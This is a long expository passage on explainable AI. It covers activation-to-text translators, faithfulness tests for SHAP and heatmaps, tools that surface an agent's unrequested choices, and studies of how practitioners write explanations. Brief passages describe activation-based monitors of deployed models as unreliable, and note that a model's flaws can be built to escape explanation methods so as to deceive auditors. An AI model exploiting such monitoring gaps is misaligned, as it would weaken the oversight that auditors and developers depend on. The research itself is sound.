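If the written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can try to read the network itself. As a language model processes a text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way of translating these lists into English. It uses two further language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training the pair reduces the average squared error

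$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the same information. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The readability comes mainly from an earlier stage of training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the original model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it to imitate another Claude model's summaries of the source text. Its later explanations kept the style of those summaries, and a penalty during the main training also helped keep them readable. An explanation would therefore be fluent even if it were false.

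One experiment tests whether the content of an explanation is related to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the translated text referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the difference into a change in the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is stronger evidence than the explanation's plausibility, because editing the explanation changed the output as predicted. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

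The translations can also contain invented details, such as a king who is never mentioned in the passage about a historical dynasty that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for neighbouring words. They look for repeated themes in the translations and then check those themes by other means. In one case, the translations suggested why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Following up a clue like this requires access to the training data, which an engineer may have but a loan applicant doesn't.

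Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to how the method scores its explanations, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a library shelf mark can lead someone to the right book without telling them what it is about. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks separately whether each claim in an explanation is true of the activation.

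*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that as training continued, the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. A modified training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details in three model families.

Lindsey writes that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, while fully explaining its mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic now bases monitors of deployed models on tools that produce these translations, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Specialists who can cross-check a translation don't rely on it alone, so a bank shouldn't send one to an applicant as the reason for a refusal.

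### Which written reasoning people can check

Readers can check for some errors in written reasoning, such as a wrong sum, without knowing whether the reasoning is faithful. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of presenting written reasoning. They used GPT-5 to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and kept 27 that it had solved correctly in all six formats. For nine of these, they made versions that each contained one deliberate mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

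The 50 participants came from classes at one university. Each worked on three problems of one type and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. They identified important steps in the first problem, looked for errors in the second, and rated how far they would rely on the reasoning in the third. At the end they chose their preferred format. A false alarm means a participant reported an error in correct reasoning.

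| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

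The plan was the most popular format, but it had more than twice the false alarms of plain step-by-step reasoning, and participants located far fewer of the errors planted in it. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation, but it had the most false alarms. A designer who asked users which format they liked could easily choose one that makes checking harder.

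The evidence for this is thin, however. The plan received 13 votes and plain reasoning 11. Each participant looked for errors in each format only once, so the gap in false alarms amounts to a handful of answers. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests in the main text. The comparison was also uneven, because only two of the formats contained planted errors in the factual questions. The large differences in locating errors are more convincing, but the series of smaller problems did nearly as well as plain reasoning. The study measured how well people check reasoning, not whether written explanations help them make more accurate decisions.

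### Decisions an agent made unasked

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps, such as building a website. Its instructions rarely cover everything, so it has to make some decisions itself. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes two beginners who asked ChatGPT to chart data and got opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged the yearly values in one session and added them up in the other. Both beginners needed to know that it had made this choice, so a fluent description of the trend would not have helped them.

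*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, presents Sidecar, a tool that shows users the choices an AI agent makes while it is still working. In a panel beside the main chat, a second language model reads the agent's reasoning, code and output, and lists decisions that the user's prompt didn't specify, such as a layout or a formula for how many dishes a party needs. The user can open each decision to see the evidence for it. Sidecar also suggests new ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

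Sixteen people from a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One saw from the side panel what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in, but without Sidecar had understood this only on seeing the finished screen. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for feeling involved in the AI's work rose from 3.5 to 5, but the median for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Because Sidecar did several things at once, the study doesn't show whether the list of decisions alone caused these changes. Five participants also mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

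*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) better isolates one part of this approach: showing people the paths an agent did not take. In a data analysis study, the 48 participants rarely thought of alternatives to the agent's choices on their own, and seeing these paths reduced their overreliance on the agent.

*Visible Reasoning* (2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services, applies the idea to the tools an agent consults, such as a search service. A separate program ranks the tools by their influence on the answer, and the user can exclude one and run the request again. The researchers checked the ranking by removing tools and seeing whether the answer changed, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account of what had influenced it. In an early evaluation, 92% of 50 participants approved of the system, though approval is weak evidence that it helped them.

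A statement about what an agent chose is easier to verify than one about why the agent chose it. If a card reads "the chart uses yearly means", someone can check the code. But the reader has to care about the choice and be able to judge it. One of Sidecar's users, a designer who didn't write code, saw cards about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font.

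## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Before a bank shows an applicant any of these explanations, someone should check that it is faithful to the model. Real networks have no known correct explanation to compare against, so the checks are indirect, and researchers have proposed many. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar, describes a review of 160 publications that found nearly 250 properties for judging explanations, often under overlapping names. A team with limited time can start with five checks, the first of which needs only a few runs of the model.

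### Putting back the reference values

If debt really lowered the applicant's score a lot, the score should rise a lot when her debt returns to its reference value. The team replaces one input at a time and reruns the model:

| Input replaced | New score | Rise | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, from 25 to 10 | 45 | 25 | −20 |
| Late payments, from one to none | 40 | 20 | −15 |
| Income, from 35 to 40 | 25 | 5 | −5 |
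| Sum | | 50 | −40 |

The two methods put the inputs in the same order. If a SHAP program had put income first, this check would have exposed a mistake.

The sums differ because replacing one input at a time, as occlusion does, counts the 10-point joint penalty twice, while SHAP counts it once. The team can confirm this by replacing debt and the late payment together. The score then rises by 35, which is 10 less than the sum of the two separate rises.

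The team also has to measure the score rather than the decision. After each single replacement, the score is still below 50, so the bank still refuses. Someone who looked only at the decision would conclude that none of the three inputs mattered.

To check a heatmap for an image, engineers usually cover the regions it ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced 30 patches per image with blurred copies, which are closer to a network's usual inputs than grey squares are. They concede that the altered images are still somewhat implausible and that a different replacement would give different results.

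Retraining the model without the features the explanation ranks highest avoids testing it on images unlike those it was trained on. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the new model may do just as well using another feature. The test would then reject a correct explanation of the original model.

### Randomising the model

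An explanation that depends on the model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the parameters of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values while working back through the network, hardly changed even when every parameter was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model.

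The heatmaps from before and after randomising the network have to be compared numerically. Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers and could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients heatmap, although the signed scores were no longer related to the original ones. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the input image stays visible in the heatmap whatever the network does.

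Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar maps aren't evidence against the method. They added shapes to some of the pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those for a random one. This shows that the method can depend on the model, but not that it does so enough on ordinary photographs.

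Binder and colleagues have two further objections to the randomisation test. A program that outputs random noise would score very well, because its maps before and after randomisation would never match. And randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In their replacement tests, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing the earlier ranking. They conclude, rightly, it seems, that the randomisation test can show whether randomising the model affects an explanation at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

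Researchers still use the randomisation test. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomising a bird classifier cut its accuracy from 92% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 (the same order) to 0 (no relation). In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depended heavily on the measure of similarity. Across 28 cases, the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, or nearly identical, but a rank correlation of −0.163. Smooth maps tend to get a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. A bank that can only submit inputs to a supplier's model can't run this test.

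### Changing the input slightly

The team can next rerun the explanation on a slightly altered input. Before that, it should rerun the explanation on the original input, because a method that samples at random may give different scores even when the input is the same.

A large change in the explanation can be faithful to the model. If the applicant's debt were 20, her SHAP scores would be −5 for income, −10 for debt and −10 for the late payment. At a debt of 21, they would be −5, −16 and −15. The model's score drops from 35 to 24 at that point, so an explanation that barely changed would be unfaithful. The team should therefore compare the change in the explanation with the change in the output.

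*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, includes a version of the test that avoids this difficulty, in which the inputs shift but the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the bank starts recording income as the amount above 20 and adds 20 to everyone's starting points, so every applicant's score stays the same. A program that always uses a recorded income of zero as its reference would now credit the applicant's income with 15 points instead of 35.

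It is harder to get explanations that are stable across models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that are about equally accurate but work differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a procedure that shifts the inputs slightly for every model in the set, reruns SHAP and LIME, and compares the results with those for randomly chosen scores. The procedure measures the size of the effects instead of giving a pass or fail, because explanations vary so much from model to model.

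*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that some of this variation is unavoidable. When features are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose a bank records both salary and total income, which are nearly the same for most customers. One training run might produce a model that relies mainly on salary, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on total income. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse the order of the two features between runs, so it isn't stable. The bank can report them as tied, but then the ranking is no longer complete.

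### Comparing methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They said methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked the features differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods.

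Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. For the loan applicant, SHAP ranks debt first and the late payment second with the original reference case, but ranks the late payment first and income second with a reference debt of 25. Both explanations are correct, yet for $k=2$ their feature agreement is one half and their rank agreement is zero.

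They then compared six methods on real data. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. The methods disagreed less on tables, though more on credit records with 20 features than on criminal records with seven. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

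To find out how people settle such conflicts, the researchers showed pairs of explanations to 25 participants from universities and companies. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP about two thirds of the time. A third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about as many concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because an accurate explanation of a flawed model should look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

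When two explanation methods disagree, a team should find out what each one compares and over what range, since both may be right. Agreement isn't proof of correctness either, because related methods can share a fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because engineers had trained the models to produce it.

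### Planting a flaw

A team can check explanations against a known answer by building a model with a known flaw. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so the birds themselves could not help predict the label. They added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every photograph with one of the labels. A network that did well on new photographs had to be using the artefact. None of the five heatmap methods they tested consistently put nearly all its attribution on the artefact. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in artefact regions that covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered attribution would have put 40% there.

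Engineers looking for a flaw in a model usually don't know what it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. On images with the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it, but heatmaps for a normal network, which did not rely on the tag, often highlighted it too. On images without the tag, the flawed network's heatmaps gave no clear sign of the flaw. When the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, it was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

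TCAV raised fewer false alarms but could find the tag only if someone thought to test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown flaws. Still, a team that suspects a particular shortcut is much better placed to find it than a team hoping to notice something odd.

Newer tests vary the strength of the flaw. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image models with increasing amounts of a planted shortcut and checked whether the explanation scores for genuine concepts fell as the models relied on those concepts less. The paper's own method tracked the decline in reliance on two datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, but three variants of an older method did not track it reliably.

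All these results come from models that researchers built for the test, and the bank's model may have a different kind of flaw. Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can also build a model whose flaws don't show up in the explanations some methods produce.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Even correctly calculated scores may not answer the reader's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its starting point. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

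The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the reader cares about. The second is that the model belongs to a family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently further away.

Now suppose someone has to judge from the scores alone whether a small raise would help or hurt the applicant. Whatever rule they use,

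$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model in which the raise hurts, and specificity is the chance of recognising one in which it helps. Both are taken in the worst case across the whole family of models. The scores guarantee nothing better than flipping a coin, which gives one half for each.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same SHAP score. In the original loan model, each extra thousand of income adds a point. A second model could also give 35 points for an income of 35 and 40 points for an income of 40, but subtract a point for each extra thousand between 34 and 36 and make up the loss between 36 and 40. SHAP gives income −5 in both models because it compares only an income of 35 with one of 40. Yet a raise of one thousand would gain the applicant a point in the first model and lose her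 a point in the second.

SHAP doesn't mislead people about every model. All the usual methods work for linear models, and a bank might never train a model with such an odd dip. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results matter less because they concern single pixels, which people rarely ask about.

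The theorem also doesn't apply to SHAP's original purpose, dividing up the difference from a reference case. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring features in groups. In the loan model, debt and the late payment would get a joint score of −35, so nobody would have to split their shared penalty.

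### Testing the reader's question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model with the relevant inputs changed. For example, if the applicant asks how a raise would affect her score, the bank can enter the higher income and see the new score.

Broader questions require running the model more times. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an X-ray model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

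*UNMASK* (2026) applies direct testing to models that classify text. Suppose an engineer suspects that a spam filter relies on the word "free". The engineer collects genuine messages that contain the word and checks whether the filter marks them as spam more often than genuine messages without it. If it does, the engineer then tests altered versions of the messages, because "free" might only appear alongside whatever the filter actually uses. This procedure can establish how one word affects the filter's decisions, which a heatmap of a few messages can't.

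### Faithful and still useless

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue that researchers should test the program that calculates an explanation separately from how people receive it. They note that a correct explanation can still be no good for a given task.

The applicant, for instance, can't work out from her SHAP scores what would get her the loan, even though the scores are correct. And if she doesn't know that "late payment" refers to a transfer the bank mishandled, she won't dispute the entry, even if the explanation gives its effect accurately.

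## What designers need from explanations and how explanations get written

Depending on the organisation, a designer or an engineer decides whether a bank's letter to an applicant reads "late payments: 1" or gives the date and amount of the late transfer. Either can explain only what they understand, so a designer has to learn how the model behaves before writing the explanation.

### What 23 practitioners wanted to know

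In the *Designerly Understanding* study, Liao and colleagues watched 23 user experience (UX) practitioners try to learn this about an unfamiliar model. Seventeen were designers, three were researchers and three were product managers. Each had up to 25 minutes to design a feature around the text summariser while thinking aloud.

The model picks three sentences from an article and gives the relevance score and position of each. Participants got an edited version of Microsoft's public documentation, which covers how the model works, suitable and unsuitable uses, and kinds of text that lower its accuracy, such as conversations. They also got 20 articles of different lengths and genres, with the model's summary of each. After a first draft, the researchers handed out lists of design questions and possible harms. One harm was that the model may favour sentences near the start of an article and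 so leave out some points of view.

Most participants proposed showing a summary next to each shared article. How they used the information clarifies their four reasons for wanting to understand the model.

Fourteen designers came up with several ideas and then dropped the risky ones. One thought of interrupting people with a summary before they shared an article, but realised that a nonsensical summary at that point would put them off the whole product. She then considered showing the summary beside the article, but worried that people would read it and skip the article. To choose between these ideas, she had to know how often the summaries would be bad. Accuracy figures give only part of this information, because an accurate summary can still be too long for the screen.

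Nine designers made the feature work differently under different conditions. One applied the summariser only to longer articles. Another limited it to factual articles, but she was guessing from a few outputs because the documentation did not cover how the model handled opinion pieces.

Ten tried to tell end users about the model's limits. They had the facts but struggled to fit them on a screen, and one suggested a pop-up that linked to the documentation.

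The remaining goal was to negotiate with colleagues. Many participants objected to using the model at all once they read about the possible harms. One said designers were well placed to ask, for example, whether anyone had considered a single mother using a screen designed as if she had a husband.

The documentation left many of their questions unanswered:

| Information requested | Participants | Typical reason |
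|---|---|---|
| How the model chooses sentences | 13 | To guess which articles it will handle badly |
| What data trained it | 12 | To see whether those texts resemble their users' articles |
| Accuracy for each type of article | 6 | To decide where to switch the feature off |
| Confidence in each output | 6 | To block poor summaries |
| Whether it can be customised or improved | 5 | To plan with engineers |
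| Usual length and content of outputs | 4 | To anticipate what users will see |

Only five of the 23 participants felt they understood the model well, and this feeling was a poor indicator of whether they had studied it. Five of the six participants with little experience of designing for AI didn't compare several example outputs, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of those six said they understood the model well, as did only two of the 17. The groups are too small to support a general rule, but the results give teams a reason not to treat a designer's confidence as proof that the documentation worked.

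Liao and colleagues conclude that designers should be able to run their own inputs through a model and test their own guesses about it. Documentation writers cannot foresee every product, and a designer's questions change as the design develops. For example, one participant needed to know how a series of summaries would read together only after deciding to help people who share several articles in a row.

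Many designers lacked this access at work. Two put together their own test inputs and asked engineers to run them. Access is easier now that anyone can type a prompt into a chatbot, but trying only a few prompts can mislead. Three of the less experienced participants each built a design around a single example output. Liao and colleagues therefore want tools that suggest examples from different categories, including unusual cases, and report how common each behaviour is.

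The study supports the list of needs better than it supports this remedy. Most participants came from one large company, the model did only one narrow task, and nobody tested whether designers who could question a model produced better designs.

### Learning by training a model

Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, had 27 UX practitioners train models themselves. Twenty of them had never designed anything with AI. In two-hour sessions, they used Teachable Machine, a Google tool that trains an image classifier in a web browser without programming. Their task was to propose an app that helps people understand their eating habits from photographs of meals.

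Participants got 300 photographs of food with three alternative sets of labels: healthy or unhealthy; appetisers, entrées or desserts; and five food groups. They could train a model on each set and compare the results. This let them question what the model should predict, a choice that has already been made when a finished model is documented. Several rejected the label "healthy" because its meaning varies between cultures and people. One participant thought the model trained on restaurant courses was the most accurate but didn't choose it, because those categories would not help the user.

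Looking through the training photographs was often as useful as training the model. One participant noticed that some were dark or taken very close up, and realised that the app could show users how to take better pictures. Another said that seeing the data mattered more to her than building and testing a model. These responses fit the 12 requests for training data in the summariser study. Looking through the data would be hard with a large language model, however, because nobody can skim all the text that trained it.

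Teachable Machine shows a bar chart for each photograph, with a percentage for each label. When a photograph of an egg dish got 100% for protein, the 100% was the model's confidence that "protein" was the best label. Despite their hands-on experience, many participants thought it was the share of the picture that contained protein. One of them found the model only partly useful because it had apparently missed the other food on the plate.

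Such a mistake can spread, because designers reuse what they see. Twenty-two of the 27 put the percentages into their designs in some form, and 17 copied or screenshotted the bar chart. An app user could misread the chart in the same way and conclude that a meal was pure protein. Feng and McDonald observed that one ready-made display seemed to stop participants from looking for alternatives.

Teachable Machine offered no explanation beyond these percentages, and most participants wanted one. Some wanted to know what to do when the model was wrong. Others wanted material for their own screens, including sample wording to pass on to users.

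The participants' observations matched 12 of 18 published guidelines for designing AI products, such as making it easy to correct the model. Feng and McDonald take this as a sign that people can discover such guidelines by working with a model. But the study had no comparison group, and an experienced designer might have thought of a correction button without training a model.

### Reasons for one output, or a map of the model

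In *Explainable AI for Designers* (2018), Zhu, Liapis and colleagues proposed a research field devoted to designers, starting with game designers. They distinguish explanation, which looks inside a system to answer why it did something, from observation, which only records the output for each input. They write that "explanation without introspection is not explanation." By this strict standard, occlusion and any counterfactual search that only submits inputs would count as observation.

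They describe three imagined cases:

- A program generates the map for a racing game from rules that somebody else wrote. As it works, it describes its choices to the level designer, either in order or as a summary of the most important ones.
- A neural network helps to lay out a city. The designer asks for an "American style", and the two need a shared understanding that this means large square blocks and simple intersections.
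- A neural network controls an enemy character in a level set in an infirmary. The designer wants to know how often the character will walk straight in, turn towards another character or avoid the building, and in which situations it will shoot at a window.

In the third case, the designer needs many observations, and can run the level repeatedly with slightly different starting positions to estimate how the character will behave at the entrance. Zhu and colleagues accept that these observations may suit a level designer better than an account of the character's reasoning, which could overwhelm the designer. Whether a designer needs reasons depends partly on what they can change. Someone who balances the game's difficulty, for example, may need to know why the character acts oddly, because the cause could be a setting they control.

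The summariser study also supports this. Participants asked for explanations most often, but mostly as clues to what the model would do with other articles. One asked whether the model gave more weight to numbers, because numbers would then appear often in the summaries. A heatmap of one article could suggest this, but the designer would have to look at many summaries to confirm it.

For the loan model, a designer can make a small map by running it 12 times. These are the scores of customers with an income of 50, who need 50 points for approval:

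| Debt | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 21 | 59 | 39 | 29 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Raising the debt from 20 to 21 lowers the score by one point for customers with a clean record and by 11 points for all other customers. From this, the designer can see where the refusal letter needs an extra sentence and roughly who will receive it.

But this map shows only how the model behaves. A designer also needs to know where the model is wrong, which requires data on real outcomes. The bank can count how many approved customers in each group failed to repay, but not how many refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got the loan. So a designer can't find out which applicants the bank refuses by mistake, even with unlimited access to the model.

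Maps of a model's behaviour and errors are probably more useful than reasons for single outputs when designers are ruling out ideas or designing for different conditions. But to inform end users, designers need to see real examples of the explanations that will appear on the screen, including the longest and strangest. When designers negotiate with colleagues, one baffling refusal may get their colleagues' attention, but the colleagues will then ask how many customers are affected.

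None of this work is a controlled trial of explanations for designers. Zhu and colleagues had no participants, and the two studies with practitioners had no comparison group and did not test the resulting designs with end users. The 2026 Sidecar experiment compared working with and without a list of an agent's choices, but not all of its participants were designers, and its main results were about how participants felt about the work. A trial could give one group of designers explanations of single outputs and another group a map, then count how many of the model's failures each design handles.

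### When engineers write for patients

Engineers themselves often have to write explanations for end users. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested how well engineers do this and whether clearer rules help. The 124 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had some work experience as software engineers or data scientists, but they were not designers.

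The product was an imaginary phone app that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or volunteer photographs the patient's eye through a special lens, and a model grades the damage from 0 to 4. Participants received a trained model and spent about eight hours creating web pages that explained the system in general and two individual results. They also had to judge whether their work complied with a policy and give evidence.

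The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the policy, which varied in length and stated purpose. The short text was a single sentence that called for plain-language documentation, the name of whoever was responsible for the system, and clear, accessible explanations of outcomes. The long text added a detailed list, including an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Each text either said its purpose was to preserve people's dignity, said its purpose was to help people and AI work together, or gave no purpose.

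The research team judged the results against nine of the policy's requirements. Almost every participant failed the one that mattered most to patients:

| Requirement | Participants who met it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
| An explanation of individual results that a machine-learning expert could follow | 68% |
| A description of the system and the model's role | 61% |
| An explanation that is clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

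Of the students, 81% said they were writing for medical professionals and 48% for patients. But 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, and 59% included a confusion matrix, a table that counts the model's right and wrong answers for each grade. Nearly all highlighted parts of the eye photograph, often without explaining how to read the highlighting. One student printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

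The long policy led more students to disclose limitations, ways to reduce them and how to report harm, though many still left these out. It made no detectable difference to clarity. The only detectable effect of the stated purpose was that students whose purpose was cooperation between people and AI mentioned limitations more often. In all six groups, most students did not meet even the simple requirement to name the responsible organisation.

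The students did not notice the problem either. Thirty-one offered evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two. None used a readability score to check the reading level. Some recognised that plain writing was difficult, and one argued that engineers should spend their time on systems instead of documentation.

Abba Omar and colleagues had expected a good explanation to say in plain words what the grade means, that it may be wrong and how to decide what to do next. For a patient, it might read: "The photograph shows some damage from diabetes. The app makes mistakes, and this grade is the one it most often gets wrong, so an eye doctor should check the result." An engineer can write this without LIME, SHAP or a heatmap, but needs the model's error rate for each grade. Many students had calculated these rates, but most of them did not point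 out that grade 2 was the least reliable.

Abba Omar and colleagues explain these results using Linda Flower and John Hayes's theory of writing, which holds that writers solve only the problems they set themselves. Many students set out to satisfy the policy and wrote what they would have wanted to read. Others simplified their language but gave nurses and patients the same text. Very few imagined the setting, where a volunteer far from a clinic has to decide whether to send someone to a doctor. The researchers recommend that courses have students revise their drafts, interview the people they are writing for, and test explanations on a real reader or at least a chatbot playing one, though they did not test these remedies.

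The course may have caused some of the failures. Students had two lectures and a lab session, mostly on explanation techniques, and 63% used anchors, the technique from the lab. They learned nothing about the disease or about talking to patients. Some also compared policies with one another, which could have hidden differences between the groups. No patient or nurse read the explanations. The judges were researchers who knew the field well and admit they may have been stricter than patients or nurses would be, though more lenient judging would hardly have turned 2% into a good result.

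Designers would probably not have done much better. The practitioners who copied Teachable Machine's bar chart made a similar mistake to the students who pasted in a software library's output, since both groups showed end users whatever their tools produced.

### Trying out explanations on cards

One way to avoid this is to let end users compare several kinds of explanation before anyone builds one. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) provides a kit for this, with 12 forms of information that are drawn from existing methods and can be read without technical training. Three describe features, three give examples, two state rules, and four supply background: the input, the output, the training data and the model's performance. A designer draws each form on a card with made-up content. Because the explanations come from existing methods, an engineer can look up an algorithm that produces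 whichever ones users choose.

Unlike the IBM question bank, which starts from users' questions, these cards start from what engineers can build. Jin and colleagues argue that designs based only on users' wishes may be impossible to deliver with current techniques.

They tried the cards with 32 people from the Vancouver area who had no technical training. Participants imagined using AI to price their house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. For each purpose, such as lowering the risk of diabetes, they chose, ranked and combined cards, and could change them or draw new ones. Most cards were useful for something, and most also caused trouble:

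| Card | Useful for | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Comparing the model's priorities with one's own | People took it as advice on what to change |
| Line showing the effect of one feature | Seeing what a change might do | Several lines at once were too much |
| Similar cases | Checking an output | Similar cases with different outputs confused people |
| Counterfactual example | Finding a way to a better outcome | Some confused it with feature attribution |
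| Rule in words | Telling family, writing a report | Some thought a person had given the model the rule |
| Decision tree | Telling similar birds apart | Even a tree with two levels confused some |

Feature attribution was among the most popular explanation types, chosen in 143 of 248 selections, and everyone seemed to understand it immediately. But one participant saw a longer bar for body weight than for exercise and decided to change her diet instead of going to the gym, although the bars didn't show what would improve her health. A designer who only asked whether the chart was clear would have missed this mistake.

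People can also like a card for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. One participant, aged 33, doubted that she would get diabetes until she saw the case of someone similar who had it. She said this made her trust the prediction "on an emotional level", but one similar person is very weak evidence that a prediction is accurate.

Participants wanted to see their own position on a chart, compare similar cases side by side in a table, and open complicated details only when they needed them. They also wanted information beyond the 12 forms, including whether a government body had approved the system and who would be liable if it failed.

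The cards address the main weakness of the students' explanations, because they bring writer and reader together early on. But the study tested the cards and not the people who would use them, so it doesn't show that a team with the kit writes better explanations. A researcher also went through every card with each participant and answered questions. Someone reading a bank's letter alone would not have that help and would probably misunderstand more.

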